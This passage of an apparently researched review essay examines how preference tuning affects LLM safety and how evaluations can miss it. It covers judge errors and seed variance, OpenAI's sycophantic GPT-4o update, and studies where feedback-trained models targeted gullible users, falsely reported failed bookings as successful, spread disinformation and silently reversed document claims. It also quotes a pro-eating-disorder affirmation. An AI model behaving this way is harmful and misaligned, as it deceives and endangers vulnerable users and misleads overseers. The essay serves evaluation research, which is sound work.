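| Temperature 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Labels changed even at temperature zero, probably in part because of rounding differences on the graphics processors. Inconsistent judging also contributed. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the identical answers differently for nine of those prompts.

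These figures are less serious for a before-and-after comparison than they sound, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average and many were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of prompts that ever changed across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. If each prompt gets one answer, the 4-point margin in the earlier example already includes this randomness. A team that wants a more precise average should therefore usually add new prompts before repeating old ones. Repeats matter more for judging what a persistent attacker could get. Among prompts that ever produced compliance, the median number of tries needed was two.

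### Training the same recipe again

Testing on more prompts measures one trained model more precisely, but it can't show whether training again in the same way would produce a similar model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested this for SFT. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, with safety questions removed from both. They repeated each run with five seeds, making five passes over the data each time, and tested every saved checkpoint on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench.

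Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied between runs. The widest gap came after four passes over Dolly, when the Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the prompts depending on the seed. Typical runs were closer together. There is also some doubt about which versions of the models they started from. They call both models instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have refused few harmful prompts to begin with.

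Still, a gap of 9 points between runs of the same recipe is larger than many of the reported differences between training methods. One run is enough to show that tuning sometimes does severe damage, but not to rank two methods that differ by a few points, such as ORPO and inoculation prompting, which ended 0.6 points apart in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school maths, with five seeds each. ORPO beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points, and another variant beat it by 3.9. Either result would have been significant as the only comparison, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of variants.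 In 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds, which suggests that changing the seed may not have changed the training at all.

### Models that look alike before DPO

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide the best test of whether side effects repeat in preference tuning itself. They took an early version of OLMo 2 1B and trained copies of it, each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. All the copies then went through the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They ran SFT and DPO with three seeds and repeated part of the experiment on Pythia 1B. The table shows how many points refusal fell during DPO, and the standard deviation of the average across seeds.

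| Model and last pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, no extra text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 ± 0.7 |
| OLMo, web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 ± 0.8 |
| OLMo, safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |
| Pythia, web text | 10.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 25.3 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia, safety text | −0.3 | 11.6 | 20.2 | 10.5 ± 1.4 |

Average refusal fell in both model families, and the seed made little difference. But the loss ranged from 10 to 38 points, and the usual tests did not predict its size. After SFT, the OLMo copies trained on web text and safety text refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests and scored about the same on capability. The safety-text copy kept more of its refusals, despite starting with slightly fewer. A developer therefore can't assume that two models with equal safety scores will lose equal amounts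 in the next round of tuning. The choice of benchmark mattered even more, since the same OLMo model lost 12 points on AdvBench and 52 on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

Some of the UltraFeedback prompts may well touch on safety. Lu and colleagues also trained the OLMo models on data with no safety content, using reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Average refusal nevertheless fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model. Results varied more across seeds in this experiment, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

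The sizes of these losses probably don't carry over to commercial models. The OLMo copies were trained on only about 49 billion tokens and scored no better than guessing on MMLU. When Lu and colleagues started from a version pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, the web-text model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% for the early version. The safety text also no longer helped.

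Results from larger models can also shift as the sample grows. For example, Plaut's persistence figure fell from 90% to 84% between versions of the paper.

### When a change of style looks like a change in safety

Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This kind of test is common and takes little compute, but it can miss refusals after preference tuning, which changes how models phrase things. If a tuned model stops apologizing and says "Let's find a safer way to handle this", the test counts the answer as compliance even though the user got no harmful help. To check for this, they used WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge the meaning of an answer, and it agreed with the keyword test on 97% to 99% of answers. Few other teams report such a check.

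A keyword test can also miss a change that doesn't yet show in the model's output. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined 658 rewritten prompts that drew no detectable refusal from a chat model. The probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request" was about ten million times higher for the rewritten prompts than for the originals. Even for the rewritten prompts, it was only about 0.02%, so almost no user would have seen a difference. Further tuning might still have led to refusals.

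When tuning has damaged a model, a test that checks only whether it refused can count a useless answer as compliance. One SORRY-Bench prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law over her vote. A Llama model that Fraser and colleagues had tuned on Dolly replied with a vague prediction that the economy would be a disaster, and the benchmark's evaluator counted this as fulfilling the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, the share of answers that complied rose overall, but the share that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell between the first and fifth passes through the data.

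A judge model that reads the whole answer makes errors of its own. If *a* is the true ASR, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured ASR}=s\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured ASR is 10.8%. If tuning makes harmless answers longer and chattier, and the judge then wrongly flags 7% of them, the measured ASR rises to 15.3% even though the true ASR is still 10%.

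A judge's biases affect both measurements in a before-and-after comparison, so Kaplan argues that they largely cancel. This requires the biases to stay the same, but a change in style can alter them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that restyling the answers alone raised a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Preference tuning largely changes style, so relying on the biases to cancel is risky.

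Different judges also disagree about the same answers. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on more than five million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to about 25 points, depending on the model and attack. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), agreement among seven judges was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest agreement between any two was 0.03, for a pair that both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different instructions. Naming the judge model is therefore evidently not enough to make a paper's scores reproducible.

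*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to jailbreaks and ordinary harmful requests, and found the judges little better than chance on average. The result is less damning than it sounds, because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only about a fifth of the flagged answers harmful (the printed percentages have the two groups reversed). Such false flags are a problem when testing attacks that try many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

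### Settings that change the result

Prompt format and other test settings can change how often a jailbreak succeeds. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with the GCG jailbreak under several set-ups a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with Meta's chat template and 85% with the default template in a popular library. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced it to 71%, and removing the system message reduced it to 47%. A team that changes any of these settings between its measurements before and after tuning could mistake the result for a side effect of tuning.

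*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varied the safety instructions given to a fixed model and found that they mainly changed how readily it refused, rather than how well it recognized harm. A new system prompt could therefore hide a tuned model's loss of refusals without restoring its ability to recognize harm.

Temperature has no consistent effect. Fraser and colleagues got slightly more harmful answers from their tuned Llama models at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but saw no clear difference in Mistral. In Larsen's four models, compliance was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

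For models that can reason before they answer, turning reasoning off can change whether a test finds a problem. Kaplan tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a version tuned only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 points less often. Kaplan trained the model on bad answers deliberately, so this isn't a side effect of ordinary tuning. However, a test with reasoning on could miss a side effect in the same way.

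### Scores that move between released models

Developers publish a system card with most major models, a report on the tests they ran before release. These cards often show refusal and over-refusal changing from one model to the next. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview responded safely to 97.8% of harmful requests, compared with 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71%. Nearly all of the drop in safe responses came from questions about illegal drugs, a category new to the tests, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Although helpfulness tuning might produce such a trade, a general increase in willingness to comply should have affected more categories. Over-refusal can also be low without a visible loss of safety, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal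 rates among its models and is level with Opus 4.8 on safety.

None of these comparisons can show that preference tuning is the cause, because a new release usually also differs from the old one in its pretraining, SFT data and reinforcement learning. The safeguards around the model change too. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it addressed largely by updating the system prompt on its chat site. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, so they blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Users would see fewer refusals even if the model itself behaved the same. The tests also change, and Anthropic revised part of its multi-turn suite for Sonnet 5.

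Outsiders who tune a closed model face the same difficulty. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, harmful compliance fell below its starting level, whereas it rose in the open models. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after tuning. Stage-by-stage releases like Ai2's avoid these problems.

### The least a convincing study needs

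The number of training runs should depend on how much the results vary between seeds. If the standard deviation is 3 points, as in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes about seven runs with the preference data and seven with a control. If it is 1 point, which is closer to their DPO results, three of each would be enough. The seeds have to change something in the training, such as the order of the examples.

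The control should be a model tuned with DPO on the same prompts, using pairs of equally good answers with the chosen one picked at random. Without it, nobody can tell whether the preferences caused the damage or any DPO run of that length would have. Lu and colleagues had no such control. Their tuned OLMo models distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one only about half the time on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so training on random labels might have reduced refusals just as much. For SFT, Fraser and colleagues came closer to such a control by tuning Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the datasets' original answers, which suggests that content new to the model caused most of the increase there.

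A study should test at least three model families, including fully pretrained chat models, because the early OLMo models lost much more safety than a developer would probably see. It should give every model the same several hundred harmful requests, both plain and disguised, along with harmless requests that look harmful. It should test models that can reason with reasoning on and off.

The team should choose the prompts, the judge and the main comparison before training starts, and correct for any other comparisons it adds. Kaplan chose the main comparison in each experiment before training. People should then check the judge on answers from before and after tuning, including some it labelled safe. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for each new method. That would catch a judge that fails badly, but reliably detecting a rise in false flags from 2% to 7% would take about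 270 harmless answers from each version of the model.

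## Do good refusal scores hide losses elsewhere?

Refusal tests don't measure whether a model flatters users, makes up facts or misreports documents, so preference tuning could make all three worse without changing the refusal score. Tülu 3 kept its refusal rate during DPO but lost jailbreak resistance. A harder refusal test was enough to detect that loss, but other losses occur in conversations where the model has nothing to refuse.

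### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

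OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before release, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test that could block a release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

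The model then validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary on the DeepLearning.AI site, relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

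OpenAI published no refusal scores in either account, so the episode doesn't show that refusals held steady. It also published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and left the other changes in place, so it's uncertain how much that signal contributed. The failure of the user trial is easier to explain, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ones.

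### Training on what an audience rewards

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a simulated version of this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and had other language models play the users, who rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped rising.

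When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told the user that the booking had gone through. This is unsurprising because the ratings directly rewarded harm, and the data belongs in the category that rewards compliance.

In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, meaning they gave high ratings for encouragement. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their profiles differed only in favorite color, and the model learned to target people who liked red.

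Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often didn't change, and when 2% of users were gullible, they matched the original model's. Benchmark prompts don't include a profile of a gullible user, so they don't trigger the behavior. The harm would also be hard to detect in a test that included such users in proportion, because harming all of them would raise the overall rate by at most two points. By the sample-size formula for comparing two models, detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 conversations with each model.

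Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when up to three-quarters of the training data came from sets such as HH-RLHF. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

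The experiment's conditions were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the susceptible users rewarded advice that most real people would probably find alarming. The benchmarks also didn't test refusal. The experiment shows that averages can miss targeted harm, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary feedback produces that harm.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used milder rewards. They had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method used SFT on the version most of them preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful, and the tasks contained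 no harmful requests.

GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items in each setting. The table gives the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Messages flagged (%) | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
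| Social media: encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. The abstract reports a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more products out of 1,024. It pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. If each message is treated as independent, only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is clearly too large to be chance, at about four standard errors. The next largest change by that measure is a drop in Llama's disinformation rate on the same test.

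The Qwen result is worth taking seriously because the share of its posts containing disinformation nearly tripled after training, while its posts beat the original model's posts 57.5% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience was at least partly realistic. But stronger evidence is needed to show that competition reliably makes models dishonest.

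### Training models to be warm

A model can become overly agreeable without being trained on user feedback. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT to make five models sound friendlier. They trained the models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten these replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content unchanged.

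The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four tests, which covered trivia, medicine, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests on the plain questions.

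The controls make this a strong experiment. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors introduced by the warm rewrite should therefore be in both datasets, but only training on the warm one consistently raised error rates.

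Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no problem. This is the clearest of these examples of a refusal score holding steady despite a loss elsewhere. However, AdvBench's requests are blatant, so the test could have missed a drop in jailbreak resistance. The training data also included refusals, since one of the six equally sampled conversation types consisted of replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Some of those replies presumably declined harmful requests, and training on friendlier versions of them may have helped to preserve refusal.

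### Documents that models silently rewrite

These studies used SFT or simulated feedback. The best evidence on DPO itself comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which followed Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 through each stage of training. The study had the models summarize documents and checked whether each summary reported what its document claimed. Faithfulness in this sense can conflict with truthfulness. If a document claims that vaccines cause autism, a faithful summary includes that false claim. A summary still counted as faithful if it added a separate note that the claim was wrong.

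The team wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a report on a large scientific study. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. A judge model labeled each summary, and the main measure was

$$\text{FaithGap}=P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{agreeing document})-P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{contradicting document}).$$

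A model that summarized badly in general would do about equally badly on both documents, so its gap would be near zero. A positive gap means the model treats documents differently because of their claims.

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the pairs into three groups to separate safety content from other content. The safety group covers social bias and health or scientific misinformation. The second covers maths and plain facts, where a false claim is harmless. The third covers political, moral and open scientific questions, on which models shouldn't hold firm beliefs.

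| FaithGap in points, SFT → DPO | Safety | Facts and maths | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 10.8 → 52.4 | 6.1 → 21.0 | 0.6 → −3.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.5 → 63.4 | 5.7 → 21.0 | −1.0 → −1.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 → 17.6 | 9.7 → 13.7 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 16.8 → 44.3 | 17.8 → 26.2 | 2.3 → −1.3 |

During DPO, the gap widened in all four models, more on safety content than on facts and maths. It stayed near zero on open questions, so DPO didn't simply make the models careless. Later reinforcement learning changed the overall gap by less than four points in each model.

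The kind of failure also changed. Tülu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 6.2% of its summaries of contradicting safety documents after SFT, and in 46.9% after DPO. In one such reversal by GPT-4o, the document claimed that same-sex parents damage their children psychologically, but the summary said that a comprehensive international study had found no evidence of this. The summary is closer to the truth but misrepresents the document, and a reader would have no way to know. A researcher who uses a model to track what misinformation is circulating would get a badly distorted picture.

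Ai2's safety score for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B barely changed during DPO, while the model's overall FaithGap rose from 5.0 to 11.3 points. But Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers after the same stage, so this isn't purely a case of a hidden loss.

#### Whether safety data is responsible

Zahraei and colleagues tested this by repeating Tülu 3's SFT and DPO on an 8B Llama base model, with and without the training examples that a classifier marked as safety-related. They conclude that safety training is a primary cause of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but their results support a smaller role.

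| | Safety score | FaithGap on safety content |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 88.2 | 17.1 |
| SFT, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 |
| DPO, all data | 80.1 | 40.4 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 |

DPO widened the gap by 23.3 points with all the data and by 18.0 without the safety data. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came from something other than the safety data, unless the classifier missed a lot of safety examples. On facts and maths, the gap after DPO was larger without the safety data (25.0 points) than with it (20.8). The safety score also fell during DPO when the team used all the data, so faithfulness and safety got worse together in these runs.

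One plausible source is the preference for true answers. GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data partly for honesty and truthfulness, and a judge following those criteria might mark down a summary that repeats a false claim. Training on such ratings would push the model to correct documents on any topic where it has a firm belief. This fits the pattern across the three groups, but nobody has tested it directly.

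The paper proposes that faithful summaries of objectionable documents were among the rejected answers used in DPO. To look for a preference against such summaries, the team gave Ai2's reward model for Tülu 3 a faithful and an unfaithful answer about each document. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on open questions, but in only 78.6% on safety content and 78.0% on facts and maths, so the weaker preference for faithful answers isn't specific to safety. For plain factual claims that contradict common knowledge, it scored the faithful answer higher in only 23.1% of pairs.

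Zahraei and colleagues wrote those answers from templates to keep length and style equal. When they used real model outputs instead, the reward model slightly favored the unfaithful answers on safety content, by an amount that chance could explain. They suspect it was rewarding fluent, well-organized corrections. They therefore claim only that the preference for faithfulness is weaker on safety content, not that the reward model prefers unfaithful answers there. They also note that the test measures the preference data and the reward model, so it can't show that DPO is at fault. Another algorithm trained on the same preferences might do the same. DPO has no reward model, so this one is at best a stand-in for the preference pairs.

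When the team reran DPO on Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was the chosen answer, the gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of Ai2's released DPO model. But Ai2 had used many more pairs, so some of the improvement may come from doing far less DPO rather than from the new pairs. The team didn't measure whether the new pairs reduced safety or capability.

The effect is probably milder outside the laboratory. On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time when asked directly. In nearly all of these cases, the model hedged, relabeled or reframed the claim, or refused the task. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. The formal style of the test documents seems to make the most serious errors more likely.

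### Why a loss elsewhere doesn't cancel a gain

A developer could reply that refusal scores hide nothing, because nobody claimed they covered these behaviors. Refusing to help build a bomb, correcting a sad user and summarizing a racist document are separate skills, and a model can get worse at one while getting better at another. A warmer model that still refuses to explain how to make nerve gas is as safe as before in that respect, even if it gets medical facts wrong.

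This is correct, and it exposes a weakness in the unfaithfulness study by Zahraei and colleagues, which counts an open refusal to summarize as a failure of faithfulness. On contradicting safety documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed only 1.3% of the claims. Many developers would accept those refusals, and some would want them. The user can at least see that the model has declined, and can read the document directly.

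Some tradeoffs also look worthwhile. In the team's own DPO runs, including the safety data raised the safety score by 32 points and widened the gap on safety documents by 7.5. Few developers would give up that safety gain to avoid the wider gap. They might want to train separately on faithful summaries, but they would have to measure both effects before deciding.

The reply fails when someone uses a refusal score to judge the whole model. OpenAI's release tests were adequate for malicious users, but its mistake was releasing a new personality without testing how it might affect everyone else. Refusal and other safety behaviors also aren't fully independent. After training removed their refusals, helpful-only models tended to endorse users' delusions, so a change in one behavior can be a reason to check the others.

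### Safety scores that follow capability

A good score can also mislead by measuring something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a model's score on common safety benchmarks reflects its general ability. They ran many models on standard capability benchmarks and reduced each model's results to one number using the first principal component, the factor that accounts for most of the differences between models. They then correlated that number with the models' safety benchmark scores.

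Some safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of ethical knowledge, closely tracked capability, but jailbreak resistance didn't. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Their finding matters because preference tuning usually makes a model more capable. Suppose that earlier models scored 8 points higher on TruthfulQA for every 10 points of capability they gained. If tuning then adds 5 points of capability and 4 on TruthfulQA, the TruthfulQA gain is no larger than we would expect from the added capability alone. Part of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 in truthfulness may also come from greater capability.

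Even so, a true answer benefits the user regardless of why the model improved. Correlations across models also can't show what one round of tuning did to one model. The practical lesson is to give less weight to safety gains that the capability gain would have predicted, and more to measures that don't improve with capability.

Faithfulness to unwelcome documents looks like one of those measures. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, the gap was 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 26.1 points in the 70B version, so waiting for more capable models is unlikely to solve this problem.

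### Tests that would find these losses

Developers can find such losses by testing the same model in situations that reward pleasing the user or hiding a problem, once just before preference tuning and once just after.

**Long conversations.** Some harm depends on what a model learns about the person it is talking to. Williams and colleagues gave susceptible and ordinary users identical opening messages, so the model could only tell them apart later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with ordinary users. Testing only first replies would have missed this difference. A simple test of longer conversations would be to ask the same factual question at the start and again after 20 friendly turns in which the user hints at the wrong answer. Systems with memory need the same test across several sessions.

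Tool use leaves a record, so a tester can compare what happened with what the model told the user. When a booking fails, the test should count false reports of success. It should also count attempts to change the subject or talk the user out of the plan, since removing the lies in Williams and colleagues' experiment led to more of these attempts. The tool should succeed in some trials and fail in others, because otherwise a model that always reported failure would look honest.

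**Vulnerable users.** Ibrahim and colleagues' method is easy to copy. They added a sentence about the user's feelings to a question with a known answer, so any change in accuracy had to come from that sentence. Testers could do the same with signs of loneliness, dependence on the chatbot or an eating disorder, and have clinicians judge the responses to questions with no single correct answer. Testers should report results for each group separately, with enough conversations in each to detect a change, because an average over all users can hide severe harm to a few.

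**Other languages.** Much preference data is in English, and tuning on it may not change a model's behavior equally in Swahili or Thai. Native speakers should write at least some of the test messages, since expressions of flattery and disagreement vary by language and a literal translation may miss them. They should also check the judge model, because a model that is weak in a language could pass a fluent answer that encourages someone to stop taking their medication.
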